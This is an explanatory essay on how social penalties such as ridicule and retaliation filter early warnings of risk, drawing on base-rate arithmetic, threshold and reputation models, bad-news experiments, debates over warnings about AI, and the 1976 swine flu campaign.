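# Social penalties for early warnings, and how they filter what policymakers hear about risk

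## What an early warning is and how a penalty can distort it

An early warning is a public or internal statement that a serious harm is likely enough to act on, made before most of the people concerned accept it. Governments, central banks and health agencies depend on such statements because the people who notice a danger first are often specialists or insiders with no power to respond to it. People who speak early can face penalties. Colleagues may laugh at them, they may receive fewer invitations, and an employer or a lawyer may get involved. If those penalties keep some people quiet, officials hear from an unrepresentative sample of the people who know something, and they may misjudge how much concern there is.

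On 30 December 2019, the doctor Li Wenliang told an online chat group that seven patients had tested positive for SARS, and he was reprimanded for "disrupting public order" (Li, Cui and Zhang, *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, 2020). Three years before the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggested in a speech to a central banking symposium that changes in finance may have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown" (*Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, 2005). In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

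### Penalties, stigma and retaliation

A social penalty is any harm that other people impose on someone for giving a warning, such as ridicule, lost standing, exclusion, lost work or legal threats. Stigma is the part of that harm that comes from being known as a certain kind of person, such as an alarmist or a crank.

Sociologists have argued over the definition of stigma since Erving Goffman described it in 1963 as a deeply discrediting attribute. The most widely used definition comes from Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who listed several conditions that must all hold, among them loss of status and discrimination. Andersen, Varga and Folker (2022), in *On the definition of stigma*, cut the list to four: people label a difference, attach a negative stereotype to it, give its bearers a name, and have more power than the people they name. The name matters because calling people "the smokers" rather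 than "those who smoke" turns people with a habit into a group that others can look down on. In the same way, calling an analyst who doubts the safety of a dam a doomsayer turns the analyst into a type of person whose next opinion listeners can discount before hearing it.

The condition about power explains why the label hurts some people and not others. Mental patients who call their doctors "pill pushers" can do them little harm, but a director who calls a junior analyst hysterical can do a good deal. Andersen and colleagues also separate stigma from the feeling of stigma, since a person can have either without the other. This complicates the study of warnings, because someone who wrongly expects ridicule may keep as quiet as someone who rightly expects it. A count of actual penalties could therefore miss much of the silence.

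Retaliation is a narrower kind of penalty, which an employer or an authority imposes because someone reported a concern. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, defines it as any act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and "causes or may cause unjustified detriment" to the person who made it. The definition covers reports inside an organisation, reports to the authorities and public disclosures. A scientist whose peers stop citing her after a gloomy paper has suffered a social penalty, possibly a severe one, even though no employer has retaliated.

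### Why most warnings of rare disasters are false

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur, and a miss is harm that occurs without a warning. Neither is simple to score. A speaker who gives a meltdown a small probability, as Rajan did, has made no error if none follows, but anyone who looks only at outcomes would record a false alarm.

Even where warnings are easy to score, false alarms will usually outnumber correct warnings if the harm has a low base rate, meaning that it occurs in few of the cases in which someone might warn of it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible threats and 10 of them will turn into disasters. A skilled warner raises the alarm for nine of those 10, and for only one in ten of the 990 harmless threats. That makes 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about one warning in twelve is right. Most of the warnings are false because there are far more harmless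 threats than real ones, not because the warner was careless.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a warning comes when the harm is real than when it isn't. Then

share of warnings that are correct = 1 / (1 + (1 − π) / (π × LR)).

The skilled warner above has a likelihood ratio of 9, so with π at 1% the formula again gives one correct warning in twelve. For half of the warnings to be correct, the warner would need a likelihood ratio of 99 at that base rate, 19 at a base rate of 5%, and 9 at 10%. Pollanen worked this out for the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will be rearrested for violence, which have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The bound also applies to human judgment because it follows from Bayes' theorem.

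Warnings can be useful even when most of them are false alarms. If one in twelve is right, a precaution that would fully avert the disaster is worth taking whenever it costs less than a twelfth of the damage. People who judge warners by their false alarms will therefore judge good ones harshly.

Tornado forecasting shows how officials handle false alarms when they can count them. The US National Weather Service aims for a false alarm ratio of no more than 71%, which means it accepts that about seven in ten of its tornado warnings may come to nothing (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*). Its detection target is for warnings to cover, on average, at least 72% of a tornado's track.

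Since the 2011 fiscal year the Service has met its false alarm target in nine of twelve years but has kept falling short on detection. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause themselves, but they point to academic work suggesting that after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings to cut false alarms. Fewer warnings went out, more tornadoes arrived without one, and people had less time to take cover. These forecasters were trained professionals with an explicit tolerance for error. Where there is no such tolerance, and each false alarm damages the warner's reputation, the threshold would probably rise further.

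### Where a warning can be lost

A warning has to get from the person who sees the danger to someone who can act on it, and this can fail at three points. The person may never voice it, someone in between may hear it and not pass it on, or officials may hear it and not act.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was launched in 1986, engineers gave a warning that never reached the officials who made the final decision. The engineers worked for Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, and opposed the launch because of the cold. The company at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its management then reversed that advice, but the engineers kept objecting. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision knew of neither the written advice nor the continuing opposition, and thought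 it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts. By the strict definition the disaster was not a miss, since there had been a warning, but it was effectively a miss for the people who gave the order.

The literature on inaction after warnings is mostly about war. *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts's 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, argues that the major failures stem more from leaders' psychology than from analysts overlooking relevant data. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response* blames the weak response to conflict warnings on limited political will, institutional inertia and fragmented accountability.

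Some of those warnings may never have been very clear. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes how the political scientist Christoph Meyer came to doubt the usual account that good, timely warnings are plentiful and leaders ignore them. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) conclude in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* that earlier researchers over-counted warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most of the analyses in question were not clearly presented as warnings, or their writers had hedged or buried the point. A writer may bury a warning out of fear of looking foolish or out of honest uncertainty, and the text alone will rarely show which.

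Stigma acts directly only on the decision to speak. It can also matter later, if a manager holds back a memo for fear of seeming alarmist to superiors, or if an official ignores a sound report because its author has a reputation as a crank. But managers and officials have many other reasons to do this, such as deadlines, budgets, competing priorities and disbelief, and protecting warners from ridicule would do little about those.

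Silence is also hard to document. When a manager blocks a warning or an official ignores it, there is usually a memo for a later inquiry to find, but a person who decided to say nothing leaves none. Histories of disasters will therefore tend to be full of blocked or ignored warnings, even if silence was more common. And because inquiries follow disasters, they rarely mention people who warned of things that never happened.

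### When one side speaks more than the other

Selective speech, in which people with one opinion are more likely to voice it than people with another, can mislead officials even when nobody lies. Suppose 40 of 100 experts are worried about some danger. Each worried expert speaks up with probability 0.2, and each of the others with probability 0.5. On average, officials will hear from 8 worried experts and 30 unworried ones. Worried experts are then 21% of those heard, so concern looks about half as common as it is.

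An official who knows both speaking rates can recover the true share of worried experts. Dividing the 8 worried experts who spoke by their rate of 0.2 gives 40, and dividing the 30 unworried experts who spoke by their rate of 0.5 gives 60, so 40% are worried. The correction is slightly imprecise in practice because the number who speak varies by chance. If only 5 worried experts happened to speak, the same method would give an estimate of 25.

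An official who doesn't know the rates is in a much worse position. Suppose she knows that there are 100 experts and has heard from 38, of whom 8 are worried. If the other 62 are all unworried, 8% of the experts are worried. If they are all worried, 70% are. She can't narrow that range from what she has heard. If she makes the natural assumption that silent experts think like the vocal ones, she will estimate that 21% are worried.

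The error can also go the other way. Suppose the worried experts speak with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.4, perhaps because alarm attracts journalists or because worried people feel a duty to talk. Officials then hear from 32 worried experts and 24 unworried ones, so 57% of the experts they hear from are worried, compared with 40% of all the experts.

| Speaking rate, worried | Speaking rate, unworried | Worried voices | Unworried voices | Share of voices that are worried |
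|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 | 24 | 57% |

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the share. If everyone is equally reluctant to speak, as in the second row, officials hear from fewer people but still get the right proportion. So to tell whether pressure on worried experts to keep quiet distorts the share, one also has to know what pressure the unworried feel.

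The discussion so far concerns opinions, where officials want to know how many experts hold a view. When a warning rests on a fact that few people know, such as a failed safety test, officials need only one person to speak. If a single insider knows the fact and has a 20% chance of speaking, officials stay ignorant 80% of the time. If five insiders know it and each independently has that same chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks rises to about 67%. That figure is probably too high, since colleagues who have watched the same person get into trouble will tend to go quiet together.

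### What divides the positions

Views on these penalties fall roughly into three camps, and much of the disagreement is about facts. Some people think penalties silence true warnings, some think they usefully filter out bad ones, and some think alarm brings more reward than punishment.

The distortion depends partly on how much the penalties discourage speech. If the worried experts in the example spoke with probability 0.45 and the rest with probability 0.5, 37.5% of the experts officials heard from would be worried, instead of 40%, and the difference would change few decisions. A few people may have suffered badly for giving warnings without many others going quiet.

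Another is whether the people who warn despite the penalty are right more often than the people it silences. The warner described earlier gave 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A penalty that stops half of each leaves the share of correct warnings at one in twelve and raises the number of unannounced disasters from 1 to 5.5 on average. A penalty that stops two thirds of the false warnings and only one of the correct ones raises that share to about one in five, but adds one unannounced disaster. Ridicule could work either way. It may deter careless people, who have little to back up their claims, or it may deter careful people, who have the most standing to lose, so that the remaining warnings come from those who don't mind what their colleagues think.

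The distortion can also run in different directions in different settings. The same experts might understate their fears in a committee and overstate them on camera, so an official who reads the minutes could underestimate the risk, while one who reads newspapers could overestimate it.

The last disagreement is over how much existing channels already correct this distortion. An anonymous survey that all 100 experts answered would give officials the 40%, so they would not have to guess at speaking rates. It would not have helped the engineers at Thiokol, who had already objected.

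## The case that penalties silence true warnings

Even a penalty as mild as colleagues' laughter can keep well-informed people quiet about a serious danger, partly because the penalty shrinks as more people speak up. Someone who is alone in calling a dam unsafe faces much more ridicule than the fiftieth person to sign a letter about it. People therefore wait to see whether others will speak, and when everyone waits, nearly all of them may stay quiet.

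### Waiting for others to speak

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how decisions of this kind combine, using riots as the main example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. It is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so it reflects conviction as well as fear. Granovetter expected untenured teachers, for instance, to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers.

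Suppose ten engineers all privately believe that a dam is unsafe, but each will speak only after a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 rises to 2, the first engineer still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. Officials then hear one warning instead of ten, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and all ten engineers still believe the dam is unsafe.

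Granovetter gave the same example with a crowd of 100 people and concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Newspapers would describe the crowd that rioted as radicals, and the nearly identical crowd that didn't as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. An official could easily make the same mistake about the engineers, seeing ten warnings as a consensus and a single warning as the view of a crank.

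Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but bell-shaped distributions can give equally abrupt results. Write F(x) for the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) for the share who have spoken by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four of them end up speaking. If it is 12.5, nearly all of them do.

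The economist Timur Kuran applied this kind of reasoning to opinions that people hide. He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating an opinion one does not hold in order to avoid expected social penalties. His main case was Eastern Europe in 1989, where governments had looked secure because so many citizens concealed their discontent, and the revolutions surprised even the people who took part in them.

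False reassurance misleads more than silence does. If an official asks the nine quiet engineers and they say the dam is fine, the count is nine to one against the warning. Each of the nine, though privately worried, also hears the other eight say the same and may conclude that hardly anyone else is worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that most others do not. Kuran thought the damage would grow over time, because people stop thinking of arguments they never hear.

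The weakness of the threshold account is that nobody can see a person's threshold until that person acts. A silent group might need only one more person to speak up before others follow, or it might have nothing to say. People also hold back for reasons unrelated to disapproval. Macy and Evtushenko, who revisited Granovetter's model, list the temptation to free ride as a separate obstacle to collective action. An engineer who learns that a colleague has already reported a crack may feel less need to report it, so the first report can discourage a second.

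### An honest adviser's reputation

Advisers can have a reason to withhold a true warning even if nobody would mock them for it and they want exactly what the official wants. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) showed how this can happen. The paper opens with a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, but fears that saying so will make a policymaker suspect racism and discount all later advice. The same logic applies to an adviser who fears that a true warning will look like alarmism.

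Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and an official thinks their adviser is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist. An honest adviser sees evidence that points the right way 75% of the time, and reports what it shows. An alarmist wants strong precautions regardless, and always warns. The official later finds out whether the danger was real.

Suppose there are 80 such advisers, 40 honest and 40 alarmist, and the danger is real. Of the honest advisers, 30 see the right evidence and warn. All 40 alarmists warn too, so only 30 of the 70 advisers who warned correctly, or 43%, are honest. If there is no danger, 10 honest advisers warn by mistake alongside the 40 alarmists, so only 20% of those who warned are honest. An adviser who gives the all-clear must be honest, because alarmists never do.

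| Adviser's message | What happens | Official's belief that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| Warning | Danger is real | 43% |
| Warning | No danger | 20% |
| All-clear | Danger is real | 100% |
| All-clear | No danger | 100% |

An adviser loses standing by warning correctly and gains it by wrongly giving the all-clear. Lost standing weakens the adviser's next warning. After a warning, an official who is sure the adviser is honest will raise the probability of danger from 50% to 75%, while an official who sees only a 43% chance that the adviser is honest will raise it to 57%. An adviser who wants officials to listen to the next warning therefore has a reason to withhold the current one.

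In Morris's full model, alarmists may also sometimes give the all-clear to protect their reputations, but a correct warning still damages an adviser's reputation whenever advice carries any information. If honest advisers begin to withhold warnings, a larger share of the remaining warnings comes from alarmists, so each warning harms its author more and persuades the official less. Morris proved that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, advice ends up conveying no information.

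With the numbers above, and an alarmist who always warns, the honest adviser does better by keeping quiet only if the later decision matters at least about twelve times as much as the current one. Morris points out that reputational concerns therefore suppress honest advice when losing it does the least harm. This makes it hard to use the model to explain silence about catastrophes, because a person who thinks the present danger is far greater than all later ones should speak.

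The usual defence of Morris's argument is that people want good reputations for many reasons besides future influence, such as promotion or being hired again, and Morris's results for the first decision hold whatever the reason. A lone adviser may also doubt that one more opinion will change the decision, which makes speaking now less valuable, however large the danger.

The result also depends on officials suspecting bias mainly in one direction. If they think an adviser is as likely to be complacent as alarmist, an honest adviser with only two possible messages can tell the truth, though with more possible messages advisers tend to choose moderate ones. And if advisers can prove what they saw, concern for reputation can keep them truthful. So the model fits an expert's judgment about an unprecedented danger better than it fits a failed test with a written record.

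Morris also found that reputational pressure can restrain alarmists and help officials identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest warnings depends on the values assumed in his model.

### Why groups turn on people who bring bad news

Advisers in Morris's model knowingly hide information, whereas Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models groups whose members deceive themselves about bad news. People working on a joint project all see the same discouraging signal, and each can accept it or explain it away. Explaining it away lets them keep looking forward to success, but also leads them to keep working on a project they should drop.

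Whether each person accepts or denies the signal depends on how the others react. If colleagues who ignore it will make the losses worse, accepting the truth means facing those extra losses too. That makes denial more tempting, so it spreads. Where colleagues' over-optimism does some good, as when a sports team trains harder than its chances warrant, it makes the bad news less painful, and denial tends not to spread. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

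Under some conditions a group can settle into either realism or denial. Let q be the probability of good conditions, let the project be worth H in good conditions and L in bad ones, with L negative, and let α be the share of each person's result that depends on their own effort. Both outcomes are possible for some groups if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L).

Suppose a project is worth 1 in good conditions and −2 in bad ones, good conditions are 80% likely, and each person controls one fifth of their own result. The left side of the condition is then 0.6 and the right side is 1.6, so the condition holds. If effort lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, denial doesn't lower it, and people don't discount the future, realism can last when the weight people give to hopeful feelings is below 0.45, and denial can last when it is above 0.225. At a weight of 0.3 either can last, so two groups with that weight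 could respond to the same bad news in opposite ways.

Suppose someone in a group in denial insists on the bad news. If the others have already committed their money and effort, the news can't improve any decision and only spoils their hopes, so they refuse to listen or turn on the messenger. Everyone expects this, so they can all deny the problem with more confidence. If people value hope enough, they will reject the news even when there is still time to act on it, which Bénabou calls the curse of Cassandra.

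People who resent dissenters during a project would have voted to protect them before it began, since denial leaves a group worse off on average if carrying on in bad conditions does harm. Organisations may therefore appoint devil's advocates and promise to protect whistleblowers, then later resent the people who take up the offer. Denial also spreads more easily from managers to workers than from workers to managers, since workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistake, while a worker's misplaced enthusiasm does the manager little harm.

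If Bénabou is right, better ways of collecting opinions will recover only part of what penalties and denial have removed, because even an anonymous survey that brings out hidden worries can't reveal those people no longer have. As Bénabou acknowledges, the evidence for such denial across whole organisations is mostly case studies and official inquiries. Personal house purchases offer some support. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, which suggests that many of them believed the optimistic story.

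### Experiments on messengers and silence

Psychologists have directly tested the models' assumption that bringing bad news hurts the messenger. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on whether people dislike those who bring bad news they did not cause. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the designs. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read the number out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence on the draw.

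People disliked the person who delivered the bad news. When participants imagined two nurses at a hospital appointment, one who gave the result of a skin biopsy and one who booked the next visit, only the nurse who gave a bad result lost favour. The effect was stronger when the news was unexpected, and it was distinct from the irritation of hearing something one disagrees with. In another experiment, participants guessed whether the next day's main headline in the Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words, for a prize of 50 cents. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose. Warren adds that in one study participants also judged bearers of bad news less competent, which would matter more to an expert than being disliked.

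John and colleagues found that recipients disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger meant well. Early warners often can't count on listeners believing that of them. They may be seeking money or attention, and even sincere ones usually want listeners to make sacrifices, so an audience has reasons to doubt their motives that the participants in a $2 draw did not have.

Messengers seem to expect trouble for delivering bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called the reluctance to pass it on the MUM effect, from "keeping mum". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once to hear either very good or very bad news. When Lester arrived, nine participants immediately gave him the full message if the news was good, but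 only two did if it was bad. The others tended to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was.

It is harder to tell whether people hold back because they fear disapproval or because they dislike causing distress. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants deliver test results. Those who thought the test-taker was watching from behind a two-way mirror took much longer to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight were equally quick with both. This suggests that they feared looking bad. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, reviewed several studies that agreed with this explanation, then compared 165 pairs of friends and strangers. Bad news took longer to deliver in both groups, with no clear difference between them. In another experiment with 114 participants, the delay grew as scores fell from high to medium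 to low, so people seem both slow to share bad news and quick to share good news.

Other results fit the fear of disapproval less well. Dibble's *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment in which 309 participants were similarly reluctant to deliver bad news whichever channel they used. The pattern fit concern for the recipient better than concern for one's image. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Where the message was important, finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good, except in Madrid. They would never meet the recipient, so fear of being disliked could explain little of the difference. Sympathy for the recipient, however, is a weaker motive when the bad news is a warning to a minister about a dam.

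The effect has more chances to operate in organisations, where a report may pass through several people. The Decision Lab cites the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiries after the Challenger accident, in which engineers put the chance of engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while a senior figure at NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. Softening at each level could produce this gap, but so could managers never asking the engineers for their estimates. In a survey of more than 300 employees of a public utility, subordinates who trusted their supervisors reported distorting information less when they passed it upwards.

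The largest body of evidence on silence concerns political opinions. In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their view is in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, making it seem even rarer. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.10 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to express it.

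That is a small effect, roughly equivalent to a speaking rate of 55% among people who feel supported and 45% among those who don't. Suppose the 40 worried experts in the earlier example of 100 spoke at the lower rate and the other 60 at the higher one. Then 35% of the experts officials heard from would be worried, and officials would barely notice the difference from 40%.

The penalties in these experiments are also small and brief. Being rated a few points less likeable by a stranger one will never meet again is far milder than losing a career, and a participant in a $2 draw has no particular duty to speak. It is hard to know whether the experiments understate or overstate how much penalties silence real warners. Real warners may face harsher and longer penalties than any ethics board would allow, and they depend on the people who impose them. But they also feel obligations that a student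 passing on a phone message does not, and someone who believes that thousands of people will drown may not care much about being liked.

The threshold model partly answers the objection about size, because changing one engineer's threshold by one cut the number of warnings from ten to one. But small changes have such large effects only in groups already close to a tipping point. In other groups they do very little, and an average effect across many studies can't show how many groups are near a tipping point.

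### The smoke-filled room and the fire alarm

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) exposed students to apparent danger by letting smoke pour through a vent while they filled in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. Only 10% did so when they sat with two confederates who had been told to ignore it. When three ordinary students sat together, someone reported it in 38% of groups. If all three had acted as they would have alone, someone would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time.

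Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, built an argument on this result in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In his account, people in a smoky room glance at each other, see calm faces because everyone is trying to look calm, and conclude that there is no emergency. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without embarrassment, since everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

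Yudkowsky argued that no single advance would make it respectable to say that the danger from AGI was close, and that experts would go on calling AGI distant until very late. In his view, working on a technology doesn't much help people predict when it will arrive. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

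The essay claims that no decisive evidence will arrive in time and that embarrassment will keep people from acting on anything less. The examples of Wright and Fermi are relevant only to the first claim, since neither man was hiding an opinion. The smoke experiment supports the second, but less firmly than it seems to. Students who had not reported the smoke often told the experimenters that they had thought it was something harmless, such as steam. They may have been making excuses, or they may have looked at two calm companions and reasonably but mistakenly concluded that there was no danger.

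Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, addressed this weakness in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She accepted that groups can freeze, and coined the word "groupstruck" for it, but doubted that fear of looking foolish was the main cause or that an alarm was usually what got them to act. People often respond to uncertain dangers as evidence builds up and others begin to talk about it, with no single signal to prompt them. Telling people that they must wait for an alarm that will never come could discourage them from acting on the evidence they have.

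Grace's reply fits the threshold model better than the alarm does. Ten engineers can start speaking without an alarm if each is willing to speak a little earlier than the next. The prediction that worrying about AI would never become respectable also now looks wrong. By 2025, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares was telling people who worried about AI to point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies shared their concern.

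Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, complained that many people worried about AI still spoke as if the worry were shameful. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take a belief seriously if the speaker states it plainly and without embarrassment. If so, speakers bring part of the penalty on themselves. A person who expects ridicule hedges or raises a tamer worry, gets a lukewarm response, and takes it as proof that speaking plainly would have gone worse. This would help explain why so many early warnings are hard to recognise as warnings, as Meyer and colleagues found for conflict warnings.

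Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the most the other guests could bring themselves to say was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and spoke of a superintelligence wiping people out, in a process that could start in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged the official, but the story doesn't show that speaking boldly persuades anyone, because the official was already worried before the dinner.

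Firmer evidence comes from the endorsements that Soares and Yudkowsky sought for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Soares acknowledges this filtering. A friend who was surprised by the endorsements still doubted that blunter language would have helped SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

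One reader who replied to the post objected that a speaker who treats a contested belief as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to more certainty than they have, and that the mistake is to tell people that AI deserves attention "even if" the risk is tiny when one believes it is large. That narrower advice seems sound however listeners respond, since an official who hears only the milder version has no way to learn what the speaker thinks.

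Some members of Congress praised the book to Soares in private, but none of them had been willing to endorse it publicly when he wrote the post. This is consistent with preference falsification or a high threshold for speaking out, but also with politeness. Soares reports that friends have told him officials probably say what they think their supporters want to hear.

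## The case that penalties on alarm are a useful filter

A penalty that keeps true warnings quiet will keep some false ones quiet too, and officials have limited time to investigate warnings. The skilled warner described earlier raised 108 alarms, of which 9 were right. An official who investigated 20 of them at random would find fewer than two real dangers on average. The more selective penalty from that example stopped two thirds of the false alarms and one of the true ones, leaving 41 warnings, 8 of them right. The same official would then find about four real dangers on average, more than twice as many as without the penalty.

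This example assumes that the penalty deters mostly false warnings. Defenders of penalties need to show this, and whether it is true depends on how people decide whether to speak and what others punish them for.

### The probability at which a warning is worth giving

Suppose a true warning brings the public a benefit B, because people can prepare, while a false one costs the public C in wasted money, effort and trust. If the danger has probability p, the warning is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. Someone who cares only about the public should therefore speak when

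p > C / (B + C).

Now add a personal penalty K, which the warner pays for speaking whether or not the danger is real, and which the warner weighs on the same scale as the public's gains and losses. The warner speaks when pB − (1 − p)C − K is above zero, which rearranges to

p > (C + K) / (B + C).

If B is 20 and C is 1, the threshold without a penalty is 1/21, or about 5%. A penalty of 5 raises it to 6/21, or about 29%. People who put the chance of danger between 5% and 29% then keep quiet, although the public would be better off hearing from them. When someone who thinks the chance is 20% says nothing, the public loses 3.2 on average.

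On these numbers the penalty only makes things worse, because the warner was already weighing the public's interests correctly. Defenders can dispute that by arguing that false alarms do more harm than warners realise. If the true harm is 8 rather than 1, perhaps because people ignore the next warning, then the right threshold is 8/28, which is also 29%. The penalty of 5 would lead a warner who still thinks the harm is 1 to speak at exactly that threshold. Defenders can also argue that warners don't have the public's interests at heart, since raising an alarm can bring attention.

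### Punishing error or punishing speech

Take a warner who ignores C altogether and gains attention worth A = 2 by speaking. This person will raise the alarm about anything, since pB + A is positive even when p is zero. Now let others impose a penalty F, but only if the danger turns out not to be real. The warner speaks when pB + A − (1 − p)F is above zero, or

p > (F − A) / (B + F).

A penalty of 3.1 makes the threshold 1.1/23.1, which brings it back to about 5%. In general, the right penalty is C + A(B + C)/B. The first term makes the warner bear the public harm of a false alarm, and the second cancels out the reward of attention.

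A flat penalty of about 2.95 for speaking would also move this person's threshold to 5%. The two penalties differ more in their effect on other people. The table gives the probability above which each of three warners speaks. The conscientious warner weighs B and C in full, while the indifferent one ignores C and values the public benefit at 2 instead of 20. Neither gains any attention.

| Warner | No penalty | Penalty of 2.95 for speaking | Penalty of 3.1 for a false alarm |
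|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-seeking | Always speaks | 5% | 5% |
| Conscientious | 5% | 19% | 17% |
| Indifferent | Always speaks | Never speaks | 61% |

The flat penalty silences the indifferent warner completely, because even when certain of the danger, this person would give up 2.95 to achieve something worth 2. The best reason to penalize only false alarms, rather than all warnings, is that someone who is certain expects no penalty, so people with strong evidence still speak up.

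The advantage shrinks when the danger is improbable. If the chance is 5%, the warner will be wrong about 95% of the time, so a penalty of 3.1 for a false alarm averages 2.95, the same as the flat penalty. Both penalties also push the conscientious warner's threshold for speaking far above 5%. To avoid this, people would have to punish overstatement instead of error, which they can do only if the warner gave a probability.

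People also can't penalize a false alarm until the outcome is known, which may take decades. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can look false afterwards.

### What false alarms have cost

Defenders of penalties can point to the American swine flu campaign of 1976. That January, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. Laboratories identified a virus related to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Investigators found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread outside the base. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) used official files and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

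On 10 March, outside experts met to advise the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they didn't argue for any figure at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

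More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, but the pandemic never came. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Vaccination appeared to make it eleven times more likely, at a rate of about one case per 105,000 people and one death per two million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Officials suspended the programme in December, and in February the new administration announced that it would replace Sencer.

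The CDC's reputation suffered as well. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Harvard's Kennedy School also taught the affair to future officials, and a writer in The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalled it as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum. Inside Story recounts a similar complaint about alarm in 2009, when two Canadian doctors objected to the "ballyhoo" over that year's flu pandemic.

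So a false alarm can do a lot of harm. But the officials of 1976 expected to be penalized for one, and that didn't stop them. CDC staff foresaw that people would accuse them of wasting money and crying wolf if no pandemic came, and that millions of people who couldn't get vaccinated might be angry if one did. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on.

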